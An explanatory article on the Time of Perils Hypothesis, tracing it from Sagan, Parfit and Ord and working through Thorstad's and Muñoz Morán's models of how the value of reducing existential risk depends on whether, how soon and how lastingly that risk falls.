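# The Time of Perils Hypothesis: whether existential risk will fall sharply and stay low

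## What the hypothesis claims and where it came from

The Time of Perils Hypothesis is the claim that the risk of human extinction, or of some equally final disaster, is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives the dangerous period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), a book about space exploration. The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) discussed it at book length.

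The hypothesis is a factual claim, but much moral argument relies on it, especially the argument for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in many of today's important decisions. Longtermists reason that civilisation might last for billions of years, so most of the value now at stake lies in the future. Whether this makes preventing extinction overwhelmingly important depends on how long humanity can expect to survive, and if existential risk stayed high, humanity could not expect to survive for long.

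### Risk per century and the odds of survival

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the research, mentions irrecoverable collapse and some stranger dystopias as examples other than extinction. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe, per century unless another period is given.

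Such risks compound because humanity has to survive each century in turn. If the risk is r per century, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)^n. At 20% a century, the chance of surviving two centuries is 64%, ten centuries about 11%, and fifty centuries roughly one in 70,000. At 0.01% a century, the chance of surviving fifty centuries is 99.5%.

Economists prefer a continuous version of the same idea. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival until then; a risk of 20% a century works out at about 0.22% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) is a theoretical paper on whether faster technological progress makes catastrophe more likely. It adds up the hazard rate over all future time. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain eventually, while a finite total leaves humanity some chance of never suffering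 one. Any constant hazard rate above zero, however small, gives an infinite total, so a risk that stays low without continuing to fall allows a long future but not an endless one. An endless future is possible only if the rate keeps falling towards zero fast enough for the total to be finite.

How the risk arises also matters, because it affects what would end a time of perils. State risk accrues for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as one in which many people are able to engineer pathogens. Transition risk is the risk of passing once from one condition to another, as when a new technology arrives. The total state risk depends on how long the condition lasts, but transition risk may not depend on time at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a "Russian roulette" model in which each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, whenever it takes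 place. Fitch, interviewing Ord, concluded that state risks call for speed and transition risks for careful management. A state risk ends when the world leaves the dangerous condition, and a transition risk ends when the transition does, provided that no further dangerous transition follows.

### Sagan, Parfit and Ord

Sagan came to the idea by considering how long some man-made dangers had gone unnoticed. Chemists invented chlorofluorocarbons in the 1920s and 1930s, but nobody discovered until 1974 that they damage the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but the global consequences of a thermonuclear war remained unclear until 1983. Given the range of technologies then under development, Sagan thought we had probably created other dangers, some perhaps more serious, that nobody had yet noticed.

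Sagan observed that humans gained the power to destroy themselves and the power to travel to other planets within the same few centuries of Earth's 4.5-billion-year history. A visitor who landed at a random moment in that history would have less than one chance in 10 million of arriving in that period. Sagan then imagined the same sequence on many worlds, where life appears, intelligence evolves and science brings sudden power. Some civilisations set limits on the use of that power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Sagan wrote that this "might be" a familiar progression. The idea is conjecture, because nobody has observed another civilisation survive or perish in this way.

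Parfit's statements are shorter and more confident. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) collects them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In *On What Matters* (2011), he called the present era humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period" and thought that humanity could survive it by acting wisely over the coming centuries. He added later in the book that our descendants could end the risks by spreading through the galaxy. MacAskill notes that Parfit did not argue for these claims in print. Parfit gave a reason only in a 2015 talk in Oxford, where he said that asteroids and many other dangers threaten a species less once it lives on several worlds.

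Ord calls the dangerous period "the Precipice". Raines (2020) reports in *How to avoid extinction*, a review of Ord's book *The Precipice*, that the period began on 16 July 1945 with the Trinity test, the first detonation of an atomic bomb. Ord argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. He considers the resulting risk unsustainable, so humanity will either act decisively within the next few centuries to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its future. His goal is for humanity to become "the kind of society that will never pose such risks to itself again".

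At a risk of 20% a century, there is an even chance of catastrophe within a little over three centuries. A period of such high risk is therefore likely to be short whether or not the hypothesis is true, because it can end in catastrophe as well as in safety. Even if the present risk is "unsustainable", it doesn't follow that the period will end well, or that survivors would find themselves in a safe world. The hypothesis claims that if humanity survives this period, the risk will fall sharply and stay low.

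### Timing, size and persistence

The philosopher David Thorstad, the hypothesis's most persistent critic, put these statements into a form that allows calculation. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), N is the length of the perilous period in centuries, r is the risk per century during that period, and r_l is the risk per century afterwards. This separates the hypothesis into three claims, and a reader may well accept one and doubt another.

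The claim about timing is that N is small. Sagan, Parfit and Ord all speak of a few centuries. So does the researcher Carl Shulman, who is quoted on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, as thinking it "quite likely" that the rate of catastrophe approaches zero within that time if civilisation survives. Small differences in N greatly affect humanity's chance of surviving the perilous period. If r is 20%, that chance is 64% for a period of two centuries but only 33% for a period of five.

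The size of the fall from r to r_l also matters. "Much lower" could mean a drop from 20% to 1%, a factor of twenty, or to 0.01%, a factor of two thousand. Evidence that would comfortably support the smaller drop may be far too weak to support the larger one.

Persistence is the easiest of the three to overlook because it is built into the notation, where r_l is a constant that applies forever. If risk falls to 0.01% a century, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting another million years. But if one century in every hundred relapses to 20%, perhaps because of a new weapon or the collapse of whatever institution had kept the peace, that chance drops below one in ten billion. Ord's phrase about never again posing such risks is therefore a substantial part of the claim, and a few centuries of experience could support it less than any other part.

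Some writers use the term for a weaker claim. The EA Forum's page defines the hypothesis as the view that we are living through a period of unusually high existential risk. This version, too, needs a comparison with future risk and not just past risk. MacAskill points out that if risk will be even higher at some later time, that time may matter more than ours, and that if risk stays high indefinitely, we lose the grounds for thinking that reducing it is enormously valuable.

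### Why this is not the "hinge of history"

Parfit's phrase "the hinge of history" names a related claim, which is easy to confuse with the time of perils hypothesis because Parfit himself combined them. MacAskill separates the two. He defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it for later. The hinge claim is then that the present is the most influential time ever.

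High risk and high influence can each occur without the other. If extinction risk were high and nobody could reduce it, the present would be perilous but not influential. A technology might also allow the people alive at its invention to fix their values for the whole of the future. The years before such a lock-in, in which a state of affairs becomes fixed for a very long time, could be enormously influential even if extinction were never likely. Influence also depends on knowledge. Later generations may understand the world and morality better, and money invested at a real return of 5% grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a patient donor might do more good by waiting.

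MacAskill concludes that the hinge claim is quite unlikely to be true. One can accept this and still believe that existential risk is high and about to fall.

### How high the risk is now

Thorstad calls the belief that existential risk this century is very high "existential risk pessimism", and uses 20% as a concrete figure. Two estimates support that figure. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Pessimists also cite the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapse by 2100, though a collapse that people recover from is not an existential catastrophe.

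All of these numbers are estimates. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Ord offers one in six only as the right order of magnitude. Its largest part is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from AI whose goals do not match human ones, followed by one in thirty for engineered pandemics. Most of the risk in the Oxford figure also came from technologies that were emerging or did not yet exist.

More recent estimates vary widely, and they do not all cover the same event. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together specialists in the relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range prediction. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, which reports the results, gives the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 as 6% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters. On AI alone, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins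 cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of extinction or an equally bad outcome at 10% or more.

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert expects a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 10% chance of one related to AI. If progress is slow, the chance of an AI-related catastrophe drops to 2%. But "catastrophe" here means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, a much lower threshold than extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists thought a catastrophe about three times as likely as extinction, and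 the superforecasters nine times as likely. If those ratios carried over, which is far from certain, the 15% would correspond to an extinction risk of roughly 2% to 5%.

A figure of 20% therefore has respectable company, but it sits towards the top of the range.

### The natural level, and two rival histories

For nearly all of its history humanity had no means of destroying itself, so its survival is evidence about natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, including any that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that evidence to estimate how high the natural extinction rate could plausibly be. If the yearly rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would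 be one in a million; at 1 in 87,000, it would be one in ten. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

Only survivors can make this estimate, which may bias it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the effect and found it small in most cases. Where extinction rates are high, the few lineages that survive long enough to produce scientists will have produced them early, so those scientists will find a short record. The bound fails if observers need a long and nearly fixed time to develop, but the three researchers consider that implausible. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a different caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum, that early humans did not depend on fragile modern systems, so their record may understate the harm a natural disaster could do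 today. The record of *Homo sapiens* alone gives a bound of about 0.1% a century.

The bound shows how much the strong form of the hypothesis requires. The lowest post-peril risk in Thorstad's examples is 0.01% a century, including natural hazards, so man-made risk would have to fall to roughly the natural level or below it. Reaching 0.01% would mean a two-thousandfold drop from 20%, or a hundredfold drop from the superforecasters' 1%.

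The same record effectively rules out one rival to the hypothesis, that risk was always high. If the risk were 20% a century, the chance of surviving the 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* would be about one in 10^194. Even at 1% a century, it would be about two in a billion.

The other rival is that risk rose recently and will stay high or keep rising. This view differs from the Time of Perils Hypothesis only about the future, so the past cannot count against it. Thorstad thinks the pessimists' own reasoning favours it. They believe risk is high because new technologies have unprecedented destructive power, and future technologies will probably be more powerful still. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who argue that risk could fall, grant that if technology has raised the hazard rate up to now, hoping for a reversal "may seem naive". They also point out that technology removes dangers, as vaccines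 do, so the trend could turn. Sagan's list provides some evidence that people respond to the dangers they have made, since by 1992 a worldwide ban on chlorofluorocarbons was taking effect and governments were dismantling large numbers of nuclear warheads. It provides almost no evidence that new dangers will stop arriving.

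## What reducing risk is worth if risk never falls

Suppose the rival view is right, and risk has risen recently and will stay high. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) found that one natural calculation makes the value of reducing the risk "large, but not overwhelming", even though preventing extinction might seem to matter more when risk stays high. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler, 2018) explains the model more fully, based on Ord's unpublished draft. Later papers cite Sittler as Adamczewski, and some credit the model to both Ord and Adamczewski.

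In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and later in *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad used the model to challenge the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. Many people hold both this thesis and existential risk pessimism, but Thorstad argues that the two are in tension.

### The Simple Model

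The Simple Model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of existential catastrophe, r. It also assumes that every existential catastrophe means human extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards.

Humanity gets the value of a century only by surviving it. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

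v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Each term is (1 − r) times the one before, so the series adds up to its first term divided by one minus that ratio, which is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 0.1% a century, the future is worth 999v. At 20% it is worth 4v, even though the sum covers infinitely many centuries, because humanity will probably not live to see most of them. At that level of risk, the centuries after the first twenty contribute about 1% of the total.

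Now take an action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risk alone. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. If humanity does survive, it has had this century, worth v, and it faces a future worth v(1 − r)/r, exactly as before. Together these come to v/r. The action is therefore worth

fr × v/r = fv,

and r has dropped out.

At a risk of 20%, a 10% cut removes two percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so the cut is worth 0.1v. At 0.2%, the same cut removes only 0.02 percentage points, but survival is worth 500v, so the cut is again worth 0.1v. When risk is high, there is more of it to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Sittler quotes Ord's remark that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes".

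Even an action that removed this century's risk completely would be worth only v, the value of one extra century. That is far less than in the usual picture, where any reduction in extinction risk is worth a share of the value of billions of years. Sittler, following Ord, calls the reasoning behind that picture the "trivial model". It multiplies A, the value of humanity reaching its full potential, by 1 − R, where R is the total risk of never getting there. Since A is immense, any cut in R looks immensely valuable. But R covers all the risk that humanity will ever face, and it is easy to confuse it with this century's risk. If risk is 20% in every century, R is practically 1, and nothing done in one century changes it much.

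Still, fv can be large. A century at today's population contains about 800 billion years of human life, so a 10% cut in risk is worth 80 billion of those years. Ord thought a gain of this size matched the difficulty of the task, since halving the risk might mean giving up new technologies or living under much stronger surveillance. But under this model, very small cuts no longer automatically beat other ways of doing good. Thorstad's example is an action that lowers this century's risk by one trillionth. On the figures above, that is worth about ten months of one person's life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

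### Fractions and percentage points

A pessimist might object to measuring cuts in risk as fractions. Going from 20% to 10% is probably harder than going from 2% to 1%, so perhaps we should compare cuts of equal percentage points. Let f now stand for an absolute reduction, from r to r − f. Survival is still worth v/r, so the action is worth fv/r.

If risk never falls, a given absolute reduction is worth less the higher the risk, which counts against the pessimist. Let v be the value of one century. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v if risk is 20% per century and 0.5v if it is 0.2%, a hundred times as much. Removing all of this century's risk is worth v in both cases, so no smaller reduction can be worth more than that.

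Whether it is better to measure risk reduction in fractions or percentage points depends on what a given effort achieves. Sittler prefers fractions, arguing that a percentage point is much harder to remove when few remain. If a given sum removes the same fraction of risk at any level of risk, pessimism doesn't change the value of spending it, but if it removes the same number of points, pessimism lowers that value. Pessimism would raise it only if money removed a larger fraction when risk is higher. This could happen if, for instance, risk is high because people have neglected cheap precautions, but the reduction would still be worth at most v, however much was spent.

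### If later centuries are worth more

A constant v is hard to believe, because later centuries may hold more people living longer and better lives. The reasoning above still applies, since an action is always worth fr times whatever humanity would gain by surviving this century.

If value grows linearly, so that the Nth century is worth Nv, a relative cut of f is worth fv/r. If it grows quadratically, so that the Nth century is worth N²v, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². *High risk, low reward* also considers cubic growth, for which the cut is worth fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³. Cubic growth would suit a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a fixed speed, a scenario the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk.

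| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v | 60.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v | 73,505v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v | 75 million v |
| 0.02% | 0.1v | 500v | 5 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth raises the value of the cut at every level of risk, but far more when risk is low. This is because growth puts most of the value into distant centuries, which humanity is unlikely to reach if risk is 20%. Under linear growth, someone who puts risk at 0.2% should value the cut a hundred times as highly as someone who puts it at 20%. The ratio is about 11,000 under quadratic growth and more than a million under cubic growth. At 20% risk, the cut's value of 60.5v under cubic growth is not trivial, but it assumes that the next century will be worth eight times as much as the present one, and the tenth a thousand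 times as much.

If value grows exponentially, multiplying by a each century, the total is finite only if a(1 − r) is below 1. At a risk of 20%, a 10% cut is worth just 0.6v if value grows 20% a century, but infinitely much if it grows 25%. Growth of 25% a century is only about 0.22% a year, which is slow by recent standards. World population alone more than tripled over the last century.

But the growth has to go on forever. *High risk, low reward* extends a forecast of 2.1% annual growth in income per head and gets more than $10^100 a head within 110 centuries. Income is also a poor guide to value, since a person a million times richer than another is not a million times better off. Sittler adds that, in the long run, physical limits allow a civilisation expanding through space to grow no faster than the cube of time.

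If growth must eventually stop, the value of reducing risk is finite and may be surprisingly small. Suppose that growth of 25% a century exactly offsets a risk of 20% a century. A 10% cut in this century's risk then adds an expected 0.025v for each century, or 2.5v over a hundred centuries. For growth to last that long, a single century would eventually have to be worth nearly five billion times as much as ours.

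### Cutting risk in every century at once

The action considered so far affects only this century's risk. Other actions have longer effects. An international institution, for example, might reduce risk for several centuries. In the Simple Model, removing all risk for N centuries is worth Nv. This is more than v, but N would have to be enormous for the value to be astronomical.

Thorstad then allows something much more ambitious, a cut of f in every century for the rest of time. The risk per century becomes (1 − f)r, and the gain is

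f/(1 − f) × v/r.

If r is 20%, a permanent 10% cut lowers the risk to 18%. This raises the value of the future from 4v to about 4.56v, a gain of five-ninths of v. A permanent 90% cut lowers the risk to 2% and raises the value of the future to 49v, a gain of 45v. Here too, the gain from a given f is smaller when the starting risk is higher.

In the formula, the gain goes to infinity as f approaches 1. A permanent cut of 99.95% would take the risk from 20% to 0.01% and add almost 10,000v. But risk would then have fallen very low and stayed there, as the Time of Perils Hypothesis predicts. Thorstad knows of no proposed action that could permanently remove existential risk.

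### How far the result holds

High and unending risk makes surviving this century less valuable, because later catastrophes destroy most of what was saved. In the Simple Model, cutting risk by a given fraction is equally valuable at any level of risk, while in the other models it is less valuable when risk is higher. These results assume that nothing of value remains after a catastrophe, that present actions have little effect on distant risk, and that growth is limited.

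The assumption that the centuries after a catastrophe are worth nothing is plainly false for outcomes such as permanent collapse or a stable tyranny. Suppose instead that each century is worth v before the catastrophe and u after it. Since the catastrophe will happen eventually, preventing it now only replaces some centuries worth u with centuries worth v, and a relative cut of f in this century's risk is worth f(v − u). If the survivors' lives are still worth something, the cut is worth less than before. If the catastrophe leads to a dystopia as bad as the present is good, the cut is worth twice as much. Only a dystopia vastly worse than that would make the cut's value astronomical. Sittler raises a more awkward possibility, that the future will be bad on balance even without a catastrophe, in which case helping humanity survive would generally do harm.

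Ord makes the best case against the assumption about distant risk. In the draft that Sittler used, he suggests that lessons from nuclear arms control might apply to later dangers, and that stable institutions for handling new risks could stay useful far into the future. Research on existential risk might also convince later generations to keep reducing it. This could well happen, but the effects would have to be large, because modest improvements are worth little at a risk of 20%, even if they last forever.

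Reductions in risk probably won't last forever. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán suggests that the effects of an action are unlikely to persist for more than 50 years. Politics and technology change, and someone else would often have done something similar soon anyway. Making a reduction last longer also has diminishing returns. If the value of each year and the risk both stay constant, making the same reduction last 2,000 years instead of 50 multiplies its value by only about nine, because humanity may not survive to the later years.

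The result is most vulnerable in its limits on growth. Value might rise very fast and then level off, without the slow start of polynomial growth or the impossibility of unlimited exponential growth. Muñoz Morán models this with a logistic curve, which looks exponential until it nears a cap. In the model, risk is constant at the equivalent of 20% a century, and the action cuts it by one part in ten thousand for a single year. If value never grows, the cut is worth one ten-thousandth of a year of the world as it is now. On the logistic curve, it is worth 36 such years, about 360,000 times as much.

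A cruder example shows why. Suppose the risk is 20% per century forever, so humanity has a 64% chance of surviving the next two centuries. Each of those two centuries is worth v, and each later century is worth a billion v. Cutting this century's risk by 10%, to 18%, is then worth about 64 million v. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), a blogger's reply to another of Thorstad's papers, makes this argument in words. Advanced technology might create an enormous amount of welfare in a short time, so a civilisation doomed in the long run could still achieve immense value first.

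Thorstad begins to answer this in his appendix on cubic growth. Demographers' best models project a shrinking population, and even a civilisation capable of interstellar travel would need to be unusually intent on expansion to settle in every direction at once. The expansion would also have to start soon, because at 20% risk per century, each century of delay reduces the expected gain by a fifth. But the point about delay is weaker than it sounds, because a large gain can outweigh a long delay. If a century could become a billion times as valuable, the risk would cancel the increase only after a delay of about 93 centuries. For a thousandfold increase, it would take about 31.

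A more promising objection is that such growth and such risk may not be able to go together. Growth on that scale would probably require settling many star systems, and Sittler notes that a large population spread over independent settlements would also be safer. Risk would then fall, and the example would belong to a different model. But someone who thinks that so much value could be created quickly without risk falling can consistently be a pessimist and accept the astronomical value thesis. Thorstad's conflict between pessimism and the thesis holds for growth up to roughly the quadratic rate, and it weakens as growth gets faster and starts sooner.

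Bentham's Bulldog goes further and argues that even a small chance of infinite value would outweigh everything else. *High risk, low reward* replies that humanity can reach only a finite region of space, and that it is doubtful whether tiny probabilities of enormous gains should settle every decision. Decision theory for infinite values is also too unsettled to rely on heavily.

The remaining premise is that risk never falls. Sittler quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to put humanity's chance of surviving a billion years below 1%, whereas a constant risk of 20% per century puts it at effectively zero. Sittler doesn't find this decisive, because a billion years is ten million centuries, and even a one-in-a-million risk in each would make survival very unlikely. Whether the risk could stay constant depends on where it comes from. If a few causes, such as great-power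 war and pandemics, account for most of it, then a civilisation that had lasted a thousand centuries would almost certainly have dealt with them, and its risk would be low. If new technologies keep bringing new dangers, surviving the old ones is much weaker evidence of safety.

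## How soon, how far and for how long risk must fall

Thorstad thinks that assuming risk will fall is the most promising way for a pessimist to keep the astronomical value thesis. *High risk, low reward* adds this assumption to the Simple Model by setting risk at r per century for the first N centuries and r_l per century from then on. Each century is still worth v, and a catastrophe still ends everything. This change can make the same cut in risk more than a thousand times as valuable or barely affect its value, depending on how long the danger lasts and how far risk drops afterwards.

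### The time of perils model

A civilisation that has just come through the perilous period faces the Simple Model's future, but at the lower risk. That future is worth

V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l.

If r_l is 0.01%, V_SAFE is 9,999v, because such a civilisation can expect to last about another million years.

Now take an action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risk alone. As before, it raises the chance of surviving this century by fr, so it is worth fr times whatever humanity gains by surviving. Part of that gain is this century itself, plus a shrinking chance of enjoying each of the other perilous centuries:

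v + v(1 − r) + … + v(1 − r)^(N−1) = v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r.

The rest is the chance of getting through the remaining N − 1 perilous centuries and reaching safety, which is worth (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_SAFE. Multiplying both parts by fr gives the value of the action:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r(1 − r)^(N−1)·V_SAFE.

The first term is always smaller than fv, so it cannot exceed the value of one century. Any astronomical value has to come from the second term, which Thorstad calls the "crucial factor". This is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety.

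If risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century afterwards, a 10% cut in this century's risk lowers it from 20% to 18%. The cut adds 0.1v × (1 − 0.64), or 0.036v, over the perilous centuries. The crucial factor, which is the value it adds after them, is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 9,999v, or 159.98v. The total is about 160v, and more than 99.9% of it comes after the perilous period. In the Simple Model, the same cut was worth 0.1v.

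Thorstad credits the mathematician David Holmes with a quick way to check such figures. The action is worth fr/(1 − r) times the expected value of the whole future, whatever happens to risk and value later on. With these numbers, it is worth one fortieth of about 6,400v, or about 160v.

The table gives the value of the same 10% cut for other lengths of the perilous period and other levels of risk afterwards. In every case, risk during the period is 20% a century.

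| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

In the accepted manuscript of *High risk, low reward*, the text pairs the figure of 160 centuries with a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but the table and formula give 16 centuries for that risk. Thorstad's 2022 working paper already contained the same error, so anyone quoting the 160-century figure should check which risk goes with it.

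### Trading delay against depth

Each additional perilous century multiplies the crucial factor by 0.8, while a tenfold drop in post-peril risk multiplies it by about ten. Since 0.8 to the power of ten is roughly a tenth, ten more perilous centuries cancel a tenfold drop in post-peril risk. In the table, a post-peril risk of 0.01% after twenty perilous centuries is worth about as much as a risk of 0.1% after ten.

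*High risk, low reward* illustrates the effect of delay with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life will follow, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If it lasts for a year, the chance of surviving is about one in 10^35, and the person would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad concludes that once the perilous period approaches fifty centuries, or post-peril risk is as high as 1%, it is very hard to see how further changes to the model could make the cut extremely valuable. His conclusion holds if later centuries are worth about as much as ours, or even a thousand times as much. With N at 50 and post-peril risk at 0.01%, the crucial factor is about 0.0036v, and making safe centuries a thousand times more valuable raises it only to 3.6v. Making them a billion times more valuable would raise it to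 3.6 million v. As in the Simple Model, anyone who expects growth on that scale has much less need to assume that risk will fall, or at least that it will fall early.

How far risk must fall also depends on how much future one hopes to save. At 0.01% a century, a civilisation that reaches safety can expect to last about a million more years, while longtermists often speak of billions. To expect a billion, it would need a post-peril risk of about one in ten million per century, a thousand times lower than the lowest in the table. If risk fell to that level after two perilous centuries, the 10% cut would be worth about 160,000v.

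A short perilous period also allows pessimism to raise the value of reducing risk, which it never did in the Simple Model. A commenter on Thorstad's EA Forum post pointed out that the crucial factor grows with r as long as r is below 1/N. If the danger lasts two centuries and post-peril risk is 0.01%, the 10% cut is worth 160v at a perilous risk of 20% but only about 20v at 2%. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth 3v at 20% and almost 14v at 2%. So a pessimist who also expects an early and deep fall can reasonably hold the intuitive view that a bigger danger makes prevention more valuable.

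### Risk per year and risk per century

The meaning of "risk falls to 0.01%" depends heavily on whether the risk is per year or per century. A risk of 0.01% a year is about 1% a century, which is the top row of the table, where the cut is worth at most 1.6v. The chance of surviving another million years is 37% at 0.01% a century but less than one in 10^43 at 0.01% a year.

Thorstad counts in centuries, while Muñoz Morán rebuilt the model in years, so their risk figures are easy to confuse. Using years makes it possible to study actions whose effects wear off quickly, such as a law that the next government repeals. In Muñoz Morán's worked example, risk is about 0.22% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and then drops to 0.01% a year, a figure picked "for no particular reason". The example assumes that the universe lasts 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6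 years of the world as it is now.

That is a modest gain for halving the risk of extinction, and its size depends mostly on whether the post-peril risk of 0.01% is per year or per century. If the universe had no end date, the action would be worth about 45 years at 0.01% a year and about 4,500 years at 0.01% a century.

Muñoz Morán then calculated the value of a much smaller action, which cuts risk by one part in ten thousand, for twenty combinations of risk and growth. The table shows some of the results for an action whose effects last fifty years, in units of one year of the world at its 2023 level.

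| Course of risk | Constant value | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0047 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 1,800 |
| Gradual decay | 0.0050 | 0.33 | 5.6 | 2,030 |
| Time of perils | 0.088 | 1,820 | 546,000 | 86,200 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.073 | 1,470 | 441,000 | 69,900 |

With constant value, the fall in risk makes the action about nineteen times as valuable. With cubic growth, which puts most value in distant centuries, the fall makes the action about 160,000 times as valuable. In the logistic column, where value rises quickly and then levels off, the action's value is already high without a fall in risk, and the fall multiplies it by only 48. These results use the post-peril risk of 0.01% a year, so they understate what the strong form of the hypothesis would imply. At 0.01% a century, the constant-value figure for a time of perils would be roughly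 a hundred times larger.

Even a minuscule credence in one scenario can overshadow the rest. A one-in-a-million credence in the time of perils with cubic growth would contribute more than a hundred times as much as near-certainty of constant risk and constant value. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a short summary of this work, rules out such overshadowing because the value is finite in all twenty scenarios, but finite values can still differ enough to produce it. The values are finite only because long-run risk is assumed never to fall all the way to zero, and Muñoz Morán notes that the proof fails without this assumption.

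### If risk declines gradually

In Thorstad's model, risk drops abruptly from r to r_l. A smoother decline seems more realistic, but in Muñoz Morán's results it makes the action hardly more valuable than no decline would. With constant value, the increase is only about 5%.

The reason is that the decline is so slow. A gain of 5% corresponds to risk halving about every seventy centuries, and humanity would almost certainly be extinct long before such a decline had done much good. Survival is much more likely if risk falls faster. Suppose risk starts at 20% a century and decays towards zero. If it halves every century, humanity has about a 72% chance of surviving the whole decline. If it halves every five centuries, the chance is 20%, and if it halves every twenty, less than 0.2%.

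In each case, humanity faces the same total risk as if risk had stayed at its starting level for about 1.4 times the halving time and then dropped to zero. A gradual fall can therefore be analysed in the same way as a sudden one, as long as its rate is known. Evidence that risk is declining, or that the forces reducing it are getting stronger, is of little use in estimating the value of reducing risk today unless it also shows that risk will halve within a few centuries.

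### How long safety must last

Suppose risk falls to 0.01% after two perilous centuries but later returns to 20% permanently. The 10% cut is worth about 0.26v if the safe period lasts ten centuries, 1.7v if it lasts a hundred, and 15v if it lasts a thousand. Reaching a tenth of the full 160v therefore requires about 100,000 years of safety.

The danger might instead return from time to time. Muñoz Morán borrows the term "great filter" from the economist Robin Hanson for any period of unusually high extinction risk that a civilisation must get through. In these terms, the time of perils is the case with a single filter. After escaping the present dangers, humanity might later face hostile aliens or a dying sun. In the two-filter scenario, each filter lasts a century, with five safe centuries between them.

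The second period reduces the value of the action by only about a fifth, because humanity has an 80% chance of surviving another century at 20% risk and nearly all the value lies beyond it. A few more such periods would also be tolerable, but the damage is severe if they recur forever. With one century at 20% risk in every hundred, V_SAFE drops from 9,999v to about 480v, and the value of the cut falls from 160v to less than 8v. Thorstad likewise argues that the claim that risk will be low for a while but flare up every so often supports a much smaller expected future than the claim that it will never rise again.

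Flare-ups in risk would make longer-lasting precautions more attractive. Muñoz Morán finds that with a single perilous century and constant value, extending an action's effects from 50 to 2,000 years multiplies its value by only 3.5, because little risk remains after the first hundred years. With two dangerous periods, the factor is more than five, because the precaution is still working when the second arrives.

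Every version of the hypothesis strong enough to support the astronomical value thesis requires safety to last. In a companion report from Rethink Priorities on the version based on AI, the requirement is that existential risks be solved and kept solved indefinitely.

### Why the fall needs an argument of its own

Pessimists think risk is high mainly because of the destructive power of new technology, which also suggests that risk will keep rising. Their evidence for a high r is therefore, on its face, evidence against a low r_l. *High risk, low reward* concludes that a pessimist who expects safety has to show that humanity will soon learn to manage the dangers of new technology.

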